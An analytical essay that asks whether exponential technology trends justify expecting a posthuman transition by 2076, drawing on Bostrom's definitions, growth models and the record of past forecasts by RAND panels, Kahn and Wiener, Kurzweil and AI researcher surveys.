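# Do exponential trends in technology justify expecting a posthuman transition within fifty years?

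## The argument from exponential trends to a posthuman future

Some futurists believe technology will bring about a posthuman future within about fifty years, in which machines or altered human beings surpass people as they are today. Their main evidence is that computers have grown more powerful by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades, and several other technologies have improved in a similar way. They argue that quantities growing like this become enormous if nothing stops them.

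The best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) says that most forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view. They assume progress will continue at today's pace for decades, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He argues that progress has historically been exponential in both biological and electronic technologies, so most long-range forecasts greatly underestimate future progress.

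Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome ageing and the limits of the human mind, also argue from everyday experience. *What is Transhumanism?*, a set of questions and answers from the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, invites readers to compare the world around them with the world of fifty years earlier. Humanity+ calls it "not an especially bold conjecture" that the next fifty years will bring at least as much change. It cites a book by Derek de Solla Price for the claim that, by a wide range of indicators, science and technology have doubled about every 15 years since the late nineteenth century. Humanity+ concludes that only an abrupt reversal would prevent the expected changes from happening in the 21st century.

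We cannot say clearly whether exponential trends justify expecting a posthuman world by 2076, fifty years from 2026, until we define "posthuman", "transition" and "exponential". Whether anyone should want such a world is a separate question.

### The posthuman condition

The most useful definition comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who at the time headed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, uses "posthuman condition" for a state of the world with at least one of these features:

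- a population of more than one trillion persons;
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years;
- cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum, in a large fraction of the population;
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time;
- human psychological suffering so reduced that it is a rare occurrence;
- any change comparable in magnitude or profundity to one of the above.

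Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a level of technological or economic development at which the human condition changes radically, whether through biological enhancement or something else. Any one of his listed features is enough, and none requires altered bodies, so a population of a trillion people with ordinary brains and lifespans would qualify.

He admits that the list is vague and arbitrary, and the population figures support this. World population was 6.6 billion when he wrote, so reaching a trillion would mean growing about 150-fold. Yet he notes that there were already at least a thousand times more people than in the Pleistocene, living perhaps three times as long, and he still calls the result a human condition. That comparison helps in interpreting the open-ended sixth item. If farming and industry together did not make humanity posthuman, another boom on the scale of industrialisation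 should not do so either. A much richer world with very good software in 2076 would therefore not be enough to confirm a forecast of a posthuman transition.

The lifespan criterion is less remote than it sounds. Life expectancy is a projection from current death rates, so a society's could pass 500 years before anyone in it was older than 120. Bostrom remarks that people whose yearly risk of dying stayed at its age-20 level could expect to live roughly a thousand years. An annual risk of about 1 in 500 that never rose with age would give a life expectancy of 500 years.

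That definition applies to a society. For individuals, Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human can attain without new technological means. The general capacities he lists are healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. Improvement within the natural range does not count. In his illustration, a person who first gains a sharper memory, better concentration and a repaired knee is still within that range. The person is clearly beyond it only much later, after turning 170 and becoming at ease in a language that unaugmented people could not follow. Bostrom concedes that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity. A trillion ordinary people would meet the societal definition even if none of them were posthuman,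 while one posthuman individual would not be enough to meet it.

### Three readings of "transition"

If a few hundred people had powers of reasoning beyond those of any unenhanced human by 2076, posthumans would exist under the individual test. But the criteria for the posthuman condition refer to a majority, a large fraction or an average over everyone, and a few hundred people would barely change the average. This outcome would be remarkable, but it would not be the posthuman condition that the exponential argument predicts.

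It would count as a posthuman transition if most people came to live far longer, think far better or control their experience to a degree that nobody can today. Somebody would have to invent the means, and then billions of people would have to get them and accept them.

Machine successors differ because they could arise while human bodies stay as they are. Humanity+ counts wholly synthetic artificial intelligences among possible posthumans, along with "uploads" (minds copied from brains into computers) and humans with many augmentations. It cautions that "posthuman" does not imply the disappearance of humans. Bostrom's shorter 2009 article, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, includes artificial minds among the possible rulers of the remote future and calls them "mind children", a phrase from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil deliberately blurs the distinction between humans and machine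 successors. He expects people to merge with their machines and insists that the resulting civilisation will remain human.

How machines fit the criteria depends on whether they are persons. Bostrom thinks uploading would almost certainly bring about a posthuman condition, on grounds of population size, life expectancy and control of sensory input, and so he evidently includes software minds in the population. Someone who denies that an AI system is a person could look at a world full of superhuman machines and unchanged humans and find that only the catch-all sixth criterion applies. (It probably does apply, if the machines and not the humans direct events.)

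The term "posthuman transition" can sensibly cover both a changed majority and machine successors, since either could bring about the condition on Bostrom's list. It should not cover the few hundred. The evidence for the two routes also differs. A successful trial of an anti-ageing drug would make a changed majority more likely but would hardly affect the likelihood of machine successors, while a better computer chip would do roughly the reverse.

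### Three shapes of growth

"Exponential" has a loose sense, "very fast", and an exact one. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collects the equations that writers on the subject use, and two of them are enough to define the shapes that matter. In the first,

X′ = gX^φ

X is the level of some quantity, such as knowledge or computing power, and X′ is the speed at which it rises. g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the present level contributes to further growth.

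When φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so the quantity rises by a constant percentage per unit of time and has a constant doubling time. If T is the doubling time and X₀ the starting level, then the level after time t is X = X₀ × 2^(t/T). A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 32 after fifty, and it remains finite at every later date.

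When φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. With φ = 2, a starting level of 1 and g = 0.02, the solution is X = 1/(1 − t/50). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third a little over six, and at year 50 the formula breaks down. For most of the period this curve looks unimpressive. At year 45 it stands at 10, when the exponential example has passed 22. Four years later it stands at 50, against 30. Nobody needs to believe in the infinity. Sandberg notes that few if any writers find infinite progress plausible, and that such a point is better read as a sign that some other process must take over before the date arrives. (When φ is below 1 the quantity still grows, but its doublings take longer and longer.)

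Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K:

X′ = r(K − X)X

where r is a constant. While X is small the bracket is nearly K and growth is nearly exponential; as X nears the ceiling the bracket shrinks towards zero. Take a ceiling of 100, a start of 1, and early growth that doubles about every ten years. After thirty years the logistic curve stands at 7.5 and the pure exponential at 8. After a hundred years the figures are 91 and 1,024. Sandberg's interpretation is that X might be knowledge and K the limit of what there is to know. The early part of a logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential, which is the root of much of the trouble with extending one.

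### The premises

With those terms in place, the argument for a posthuman transition by 2076 has four premises.

1. Key technologies have improved exponentially.
2. They will go on doing so for long enough.
3. Improvement on that scale yields capacities beyond the human range.
4. People, or machines, will put those capacities to use widely enough by 2076 to bring about a posthuman condition.

Everything in the first premise hangs on the word "key". Fifty years of exponential growth can mean almost anything, depending on the doubling time, as some of the rates that appear in this literature show:

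| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in fifty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar, as of 2001 (Kurzweil) | 1 year | about 1,100 trillion times |
| Computer performance (Humanity+) | 18 months | about 11 billion times |
| Indicators of science and technology (Humanity+) | 15 years | about 10 times |
| World economy (Bostrom) | about 20 years | about 6 times |

All four rows show exponential trends, but only the top two, which describe computers, seem to lead toward a posthuman future. Bostrom objects to Kurzweil's argument that a hand-picked set of fast-moving technologies may be a poor index of technological development as a whole. He suggests that economic growth may be a better one because it weights each innovation by its economic importance. Kurzweil could reply that a single fast technology would be enough if it is the right one. That may be true, but the argument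 would then be about computing rather than technology in general, and the breadth of the trends would no longer support it.

The second premise doesn't require any particular device to improve forever. In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to end by 2019. He claimed that computing had already passed through five "paradigms", from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and that whenever one reaches its limits, another takes over. The premise therefore depends on a new technology being available each time an old one stops improving. How long is "long enough" depends on the target, which comes from the third premise.

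The curves measure calculations per dollar or transistors per chip, whereas the posthuman criteria concern years of life, powers of thought, suffering and numbers of persons. The argument therefore needs a way to convert one into the other. Humanity+ does this by observing that computers will approach the computational power of a human brain. That gives a number of operations per second but does not specify what program would turn them into thought. For lifespan, there is not even a known quantity of computation that equals a year of life.

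The fourth premise concerns whether people will use these capabilities. Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. Humanity+ predicts that humans will sooner or later have the *option* of becoming posthuman, and that many will take it unless they are forcibly prevented. Those many may not be a majority, and neither statement includes a date.

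Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each add up. For illustration, someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about 41 per cent. Even if the argument fails, a breakthrough that no trend foreshadowed might still make its conclusion true. Transhumanists make the related point that there are several independent routes to a posthuman future, so if one is blocked, humanity can try another. This helps support the third premise, but it helps the second and fourth much less, because a long economic depression or a general reluctance to alter human beings would slow several routes together.

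Some writers add a fifth premise, that the growth rate itself increases. This is central to what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each generation of technology helps to build the next, and that success attracts more resources. His evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, measured by speed per unit of cost. On a scale where steady exponential growth would form a straight line, the points curve upwards. Speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Growth of this kind eventually exceeds any exponential, but Kurzweil does not consider it hyperbolic. He writes that the growth rates remain finite, though extraordinarily large.

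From this he concludes that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, people will see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 calendar years, and about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end gives these figures: 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years make 100. A rate that doubles smoothly gives about 67 years' worth in 25 years and a little under 15,000 in a hundred. This difference matters little compared with the uncertainty about what a "year of progress" measures and whether 15,000 of them would include a cure for ageing.

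The fifth premise, acceleration, is optional because steady doubling also reaches any finite level if it continues long enough. Acceleration would get there sooner, which matters given the 2076 deadline. But it makes the argument harder to defend, because proponents must show both that growth will continue and that its rate will keep rising.

### Four futures and a conjecture

Bostrom sorts the long-term possibilities for humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He uses "extinction" here to mean that humanity dies out within, say, a hundred thousand years and nothing replaces it. If humanity ends by turning into something else, that outcome belongs under posthumanity.

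Recurrent collapse is a cycle in which civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. He finds this scenario hard to defend. The cause of the collapses must bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone, and it must keep development within a fairly narrow band. If each cycle carries some chance of extinction or of a breakthrough to the posthuman level, the pattern will almost surely end one day, unless that chance shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next.

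A plateau could begin now or after further growth. Bostrom thinks it implausible that history has just reached its final level, given how fast things have been changing. A later plateau would need a cause, and he considers three. The first is physical law, but it seems to permit posthuman forms of organisation. The second is technical difficulty, which would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and be impossible to break down into steps people can take one at a time. The third is a choice by humanity to stop. That choice would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years, and a regime able to enforce it (by mind control, for example) might itself amount to a posthuman condition.

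Posthumanity is the remaining family, and Bostrom's confidence in it rests on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. According to this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where the sand falls determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives a broader version that covers all capabilities the laws of physics allow, not just important basic ones.

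Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would never achieve it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could, even as research continues on everything else. One can also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met, because research will one day stop.

### Why "eventually" does not give "within fifty years"

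Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply a date. The box eventually fills, but the comparison does not specify its size or how fast it is being filled. Suppose that each year brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a posthuman transition, and set extinction aside. The transition is then more than 99 per cent likely within 5,000 years, but only about 5 per cent likely within the next fifty. A person who holds those beliefs can agree with Bostrom about the long run and still consider a transition by 2076 very unlikely.

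Bostrom asks those who doubt radical technologies whether they think these technologies will never arrive, even in 200 or 10,000 years, or only that they will take a long time. This is a good challenge to anyone who says "never", but a sceptic can accept that the technologies will arrive within 10,000 years and still doubt that they will arrive within 50.

His case against a plateau is much weaker over a fifty-year horizon. He dismisses the difficulty of having many hard steps to complete because it shows only that progress will take a long time, and he says that he is not much concerned with timescales at that point. But a long delay matters when the deadline is 2076. A ban would have to be global and permanent to keep humanity below the posthuman level forever, whereas a few decades of caution in the leading countries might be enough to push the transition past 2076. The four families also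 don't cover every possibility for that year, since the world could still be human and on its way to a posthuman condition in 2300.

It is possible to be more confident about the far future than about the next half-century. In Bostrom's example, we may not know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but we know that she will have arrived after five hours. The exponential argument requires a prediction of the first kind. Humanity+ concedes much of this in its answer about timing, which notes that the moon landing came sooner than most people expected, while fusion power has still not arrived after decades of anticipation. Humanity+ says that one can often give good grounds for thinking that a technology will come, but usually only "informed guesses" about how long it will take.

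### Sudden and soon

The word "singularity" makes it harder to focus on the question of dates. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Bostrom uses the term for a period of extremely rapid growth in which humanity abruptly becomes posthuman. He observes that people who believe such a period will occur usually also believe it will come within a few decades, but he calls these two claims "quite distinct".

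The claim that the transition will be sudden and the claim that it will come early rest on different evidence. The case for suddenness rests on feedback, as in the statistician I. J. Good's hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. If Good was right, change would be very fast once such machines exist, but that doesn't imply they will exist by any given year. Changing one constant in the hyperbolic formula can move the year it reaches infinity from 2076 to 2576. The case for an early date rests on where the trend lines stand now and how steeply they climb, and it doesn't require an abrupt change. A society could cross one of Bostrom's thresholds in 2070 after decades of steady improvement, and its members might argue for years about when it happened.

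Even the two most famous forecasters of a singularity, who both thought it would come soon, differ on how it would happen. Bostrom reads Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, as predicting a nearly overnight transformation by runaway artificial intelligence, whereas Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate steadily on many fronts.

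## What futurists have forecast and how the forecasts turned out

Vinge and Kurzweil are only two people, both well known for expecting a singularity. The exponential argument would carry more authority if mainstream futurists also expected a posthuman transition within fifty years. Whether they do depends on what "expect" means and who counts as mainstream.

A futurist who forecasts the transition by 2076 claims that it will probably happen, while one who calls it possible may give it only one chance in fifty. Fisher and Severini (2025) draw a related distinction in *Making AI Inevitable* among people who think artificial intelligence will transform society. In 1983 Vinge argued that the singularity was inevitable, and that the process leading to it was unpredictable and "not important". Bostrom claims only that posthumanity is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence (a mind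 far better than the best human brains in practically every field) proves feasible.

There is no agreed definition of a futurist, but Olaf Helmer and Herman Kahn are as mainstream as any. Both worked at RAND, a research organisation in California that began as an arm of the US Air Force and produced much of the futurist establishment. At RAND in the late 1950s, Helmer developed the Delphi method of polling experts. He co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968, according to the institute's *Our Future History*. Kahn, a nuclear strategist, left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute in 1961 and then turned to long-range forecasting. He wrote *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, quotes a biographer who called it "the fundamental text" of futurology. Transhumanists and believers in the singularity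 form a separate movement, though some of them have held prominent posts at universities and technology companies.

### RAND's panels of 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Helmer and a consultant, T. J. Gordon, asked experts to look fifty years ahead, the same span as from 2026 to 2076. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents served on six panels, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

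The panels never met. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Members of the science panel first named breakthroughs they thought urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, producing a list of 49. They then estimated the probability that each breakthrough would arrive in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to calculate the year by which each member thought the chance had reached 50 per cent. In later rounds they told members where the majority stood and asked dissenters for their reasons. Opinions usually converged, and across the repeated questions the typical spread shrank to about five-eighths of its original size.

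These are some of the final answers:

| Development | Panel | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | Science | 1986 | 1980–2000 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on standard IQ tests | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | Science | 1994 | 1983–2000 |
| Chemical correction of some hereditary defects (feasibility only) | Science | 2000 | 1990–2010 |
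| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 2600 | 1997–never |

The science panel also considered chemical control of ageing that would add 50 years to the human lifespan. Its median date must have been 2020, because Gordon and Helmer listed the breakthroughs in order of median date and placed this one between two items dated 2020.

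These answers partly support the claim about mainstream futurists. Respectable experts, polled by a respectable institution, dated both a large extension of life and an enhancement of intelligence only slightly more than fifty years ahead. But at least a quarter of the science panel thought that the brain–computer link would never come, and the panel still disagreed after several rounds of questions. The predicted advances also would not have been enough for a posthuman transition. Gordon and Helmer took the control of ageing to mean a life expectancy of over 100 years, whereas Bostrom's threshold is 500. The brain–computer link would meet his cognitive criterion only if it raised a large fraction of the population far above today's best minds, and nobody asked the panels how many people would have one.

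Gordon and Helmer were cautious about these items. Of their pictures of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100, only the last included the control of ageing and the brain–computer link, and they claimed no consensus for it. But they warned that selective life extension and genetic control lay "just below the horizon", perhaps a generation or two away. So mainstream futurists were taking parts of the posthuman condition seriously more than sixty years ago, though they were not forecasting the condition itself.

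Gordon and Helmer also measured how much more the panelists' answers varied for more distant events. For an event with a median date *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. If the same held today, and a panel's median date for a posthuman transition were 2076, a quarter of its members would name a year before 2059 and another quarter a year after 2109. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels when they would be 90 per cent confident of an event, and the typical answer was 1.8 times as far away as the fifty-fifty date. At that ratio, someone 90 per cent confident of a transition by 2076 would put the fifty-fifty date at about 2054.

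The panels' results were mixed. Their composite pictures included a permanent Moon base by 1984, and a crewed Mars landing and fusion power by 2000, none of which happened. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, published on RAND's own website, Bauman (2020) credits the panels with foreseeing artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation, but notes that ageing remains uncontrolled. The brain–computer link is also overdue, since the implants of 2026 help some paralysed people operate machines but do not extend anyone's intelligence.

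The experts were too cautious about population growth. They expected it to fall well below a simple extrapolation of the past, and their median forecast for 2100 was about 8 billion people. Bauman points out that the population had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. So far, their population forecast would have been more accurate if they had relied less on their own judgement and stayed closer to the trend.

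### Dates for a singularity

People were deriving a singularity from exponential growth before electronic computers existed. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought itself, and predicted that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Much like the argument examined here, his reasoning took one quantity that had grown at a steady rate, treated it as a measure of progress in general, and extrapolated to a date. Hardly anyone today would choose coal as the measure, and the rate of progress had not become infinite by the end of 2025.

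In the 1965 article that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The human era had not ended when the thirty years ran out in 2023, but 2030 is still four years away, and AI has improved so fast that it would be rash to call the forecast wrong already.

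Moravec's best-known forecasts concern hardware. In 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would match the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s. This claim is narrower than Vinge's because it doesn't cover software.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He repeated that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), along with 2029 for human-level artificial intelligence. His consistency is to his credit, because a forecast that is postponed every year can never be proved wrong. But it doesn't make 2045 more likely, since he could have kept the date whether or not it was right.

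All of these forecasts except Adams's depend mainly on machine intelligence. Kurzweil also expects human bodies and brains to change, but he expects intelligent machines to help change them. If the forecasts about machines are wrong, there is little left to support the predicted dates for changes in human beings.

### What transhumanists and a government report expected

*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), an earlier edition of the Humanity+ questions and answers, reported dates circulating among transhumanists, including one for the first assembler. An assembler is a microscopic machine that could build almost any stable structure, including copies of itself. It is the central device of molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build objects with every atom in its chosen place. Bostrom wrote that insiders commonly guessed the first assembler would arrive around 2018, give or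 take a decade. He allowed that it could take much longer.

That range ends in 2028, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. The optimism was based on the engineer K. Eric Drexler's detailed argument that assemblers were consistent with the laws of chemistry, and on there being several ways to make the first one. A team might use a microscope tip to position molecules, design chemicals that assemble themselves, or adapt the protein-building machinery of living cells. These are reasons to think an assembler is possible, but they provide no way to calculate the date 2018.

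Many transhumanists expected superintelligence before 2050. Bostrom considered its hardware and software separately, and the exponential trend in computing power gave a date only for the hardware. Common estimates of the brain's processing power ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions per second. IBM was building a machine, due in 2005, that would perform about 2 × 10¹⁴, already above the lower figure. If computing power went on doubling every 18 months, a successor would reach the upper figure about 13 years later, around 2018. Bostrom concluded that brain-equivalent hardware was quite likely within a couple of decades. He said the timing of the software was harder to estimate, and offered several possible methods but no year.

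He was more cautious about changes to the human body than the movement's reputation would suggest. He doubted that germ-line enhancement, which alters genes that children inherit, would ever have a large impact on the world. Researchers would have to develop and test the techniques, many parents would have to use them, and the children would have to grow up. He thought this would take at least forty or fifty years, which from 2003 means 2043 to 2053 at the earliest. He expected more direct methods of enhancement to arrive first. He also thought it too optimistic to put the chance of a disaster that prevents posthumanity below 20 per cent.

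In the later edition, Humanity+ claims that the vast majority of transhumanists expect both superintelligence and nanotechnology in less than a hundred years, and that many expect them well within the first third of this century (before about 2033). This is not a poll of futurists, because people join the movement partly because they find such changes plausible. Humanity+ also notes more disagreement about superintelligence than about nanotechnology, both on whether it could be done and on when. Since then artificial intelligence has advanced quickly and no molecular assembler has appeared, so agreement among enthusiasts was a poor guide to which technology would come first.

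Humanity+ acknowledges that arguing from past forecasts is weak. It quotes Wilbur Wright, who reportedly said in 1901 that nobody would master flight for a thousand years, but it grants that a list of predicted breakthroughs that never came would be as long as a list of mistaken dismissals like his. It recommends studying physical and engineering constraints instead, which again bears more on whether a technology will come than on when.

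The closest thing to an official endorsement was *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge and sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It lists twenty ways in which combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science could benefit humanity in ten to twenty years, including fast, direct connections between brains and machines. Listing possible benefits committed the editors to much less than Vinge's window committed him. The twenty years ended in 2022 without brain–machine connections in general use.

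### What surveys of experts ask

Polls avoid some of the problems of relying on famous individuals, but the large modern ones are mostly about machines. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a separate question about when it would become possible to automate every occupation fully, the combined forecast was 2116.

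The questions about tasks and occupations sound almost alike, since an occupation consists of tasks, but one answer falls 29 years before the 2076 deadline and the other 40 years after it. Anyone citing AI researchers in support of a transition by 2076 has to choose between the two wordings, and that choice affects the conclusion more than most arguments about the technology do.

Neither wording describes a posthuman condition, since machines might do every job while people lived no longer, thought no better and suffered as much as they do now. Gordon and Helmer asked directly about ageing and the brain, so their old study is more useful in that respect, but they received only 14 or 15 completed questionnaires per panel in a typical round.

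### How the forecasts have scored

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

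That would be a respectable result for long shots, but Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a great likelihood of each innovation succeeding by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser considers the charitable reading that they meant only that most items had a good chance, but he finds evidence against it in their separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They said they would bet on these at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83 per cent, so if the 25 were really less likely than the 100, each of the 100 must have had a probability above that. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

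He cautions that many of the forecasts were so vague that the judges disagreed about them. He also notes that no one polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to know whether an informed person would have done better or worse than 45 per cent.

For the posthuman question, the breakdown by subject matters more than the overall score. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including one for computers and communication and another for health and human beings. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct. The whole list scored about 45 per cent, so the other fields together must have scored lower. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Two of the four worst predicted human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two concerned peaceful uses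 of nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Kahn and Wiener were apparently better at forecasting computing than changes to the human body.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil published in 1999 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Eighteen people from two internet forums signed up and nine took part. They rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Kurzweil had scored himself at 102 correct out of 108 (94 per cent) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent) on another.

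Vague wording accounts for some of this gap, since authors tend to read their own words generously. The method of counting also matters. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, then wondered whether predicting ordinary roads deserved any credit. Armstrong thought Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own predictions. In Armstrong's view, even 30 per cent accuracy was far better than chance for claims this specific. Several commenters replied that nobody knew what the chance rate was.

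Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from the same book, and 34 people sent in ratings. Slashdot reported that they judged 12 per cent of the predictions true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Kurzweil's predictions from the same year were therefore much less accurate at twenty years than at ten. Two results are too few to extrapolate soundly to fifty years, but they give no reason to expect forecasts to improve at longer range.

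Some of the failed predictions may still come true later. One of Kurzweil's defenders argued that it was unfair to mark down a prediction about solar power that was off by only two or three years. This is a reasonable complaint when judging his general picture of the future, but not when judging whether a deadline will be met. If the transition came in 2110, much of Kurzweil's outlook would be right, but the fifty-year forecast would still be false.

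Another commenter, looking over the predictions in 2020, thought that Kurzweil had tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and had done much better on software. This is one reader's impression, which Armstrong didn't test, but it agrees with Albright's finding that the forecasts about human beings were not the strong ones.

### Expertise, selection and surprise

There is little evidence that relying on better experts would make forecasts more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions made by Americans in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions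 about the technologies themselves. A posthuman transition would largely be an effect of new technologies, so forecasts of it belong to the less accurate kind.

Group methods have also had disappointing results. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes how researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The predictions had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

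The standard collection of old AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's, published in 2012. Of its 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, they found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, whether the forecaster wrote in the 1960s or the 2000s. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar answers, but that comparison was flawed. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, it seems to have grouped predictions by whether they rested on expert authority rather than by whether an expert made them. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil all appear in both groups. The clustering at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that mistake, and it suggests that many forecasters chose a distance that felt exciting but safe.

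Selection bias affects nearly all of this evidence. People who expect the world of 2076 to be recognisably human have little reason to write a book about it, so published dates come disproportionately from people who expect dramatic change. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel for urgently needed breakthroughs, which invited members to list what they hoped for. AI researchers have chosen careers in a technology they presumably think will matter. Researchers who score old forecasts also pick famous ones, and Kahn and Kurzweil may have become famous for being bold. This bias gives sceptics only limited support, however, because Wise found that predictions of no change were neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change.

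Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year.

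Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, so a person who discounts every early date because Good was wrong in 1965 is ignoring the forecasts that turned out to be too late. This record is a reason to spread one's estimate over a wide range of years, some of them well before 2076. The errors in biology have been less balanced. The Human Genome Project finished ahead of schedule, which Bostrom attributes to unexpectedly rapid improvement in the instruments, but it only read genes. The forecasts above of radical changes to the human body, through slower ageing or hibernation, have so far all been too early.

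## How fast technologies improve and how far their curves can be projected

Forecasts like Kahn's and Kurzweil's mix evidence with personal judgement, which makes it hard to learn from their mistakes. Trend extrapolation is easier to check because it fits a curve to past data and extends it by a fixed rule. Anyone can apply the same rule to older data and see how well it would have predicted what came next. Researchers have done this for dozens of technologies and found that the curves predict fairly well for ten or twenty years, but hardly any of the data go back far enough to test forecasts of fifty years.

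### Moore's law and Wright's law

The most famous technology curve is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a computer chip would double about every two years, or grow by 41 per cent a year. Smaller transistors are also faster and cheaper and use less power, so people soon applied Moore's law more broadly, for instance to a doubling of computing speed every 18 months (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*).

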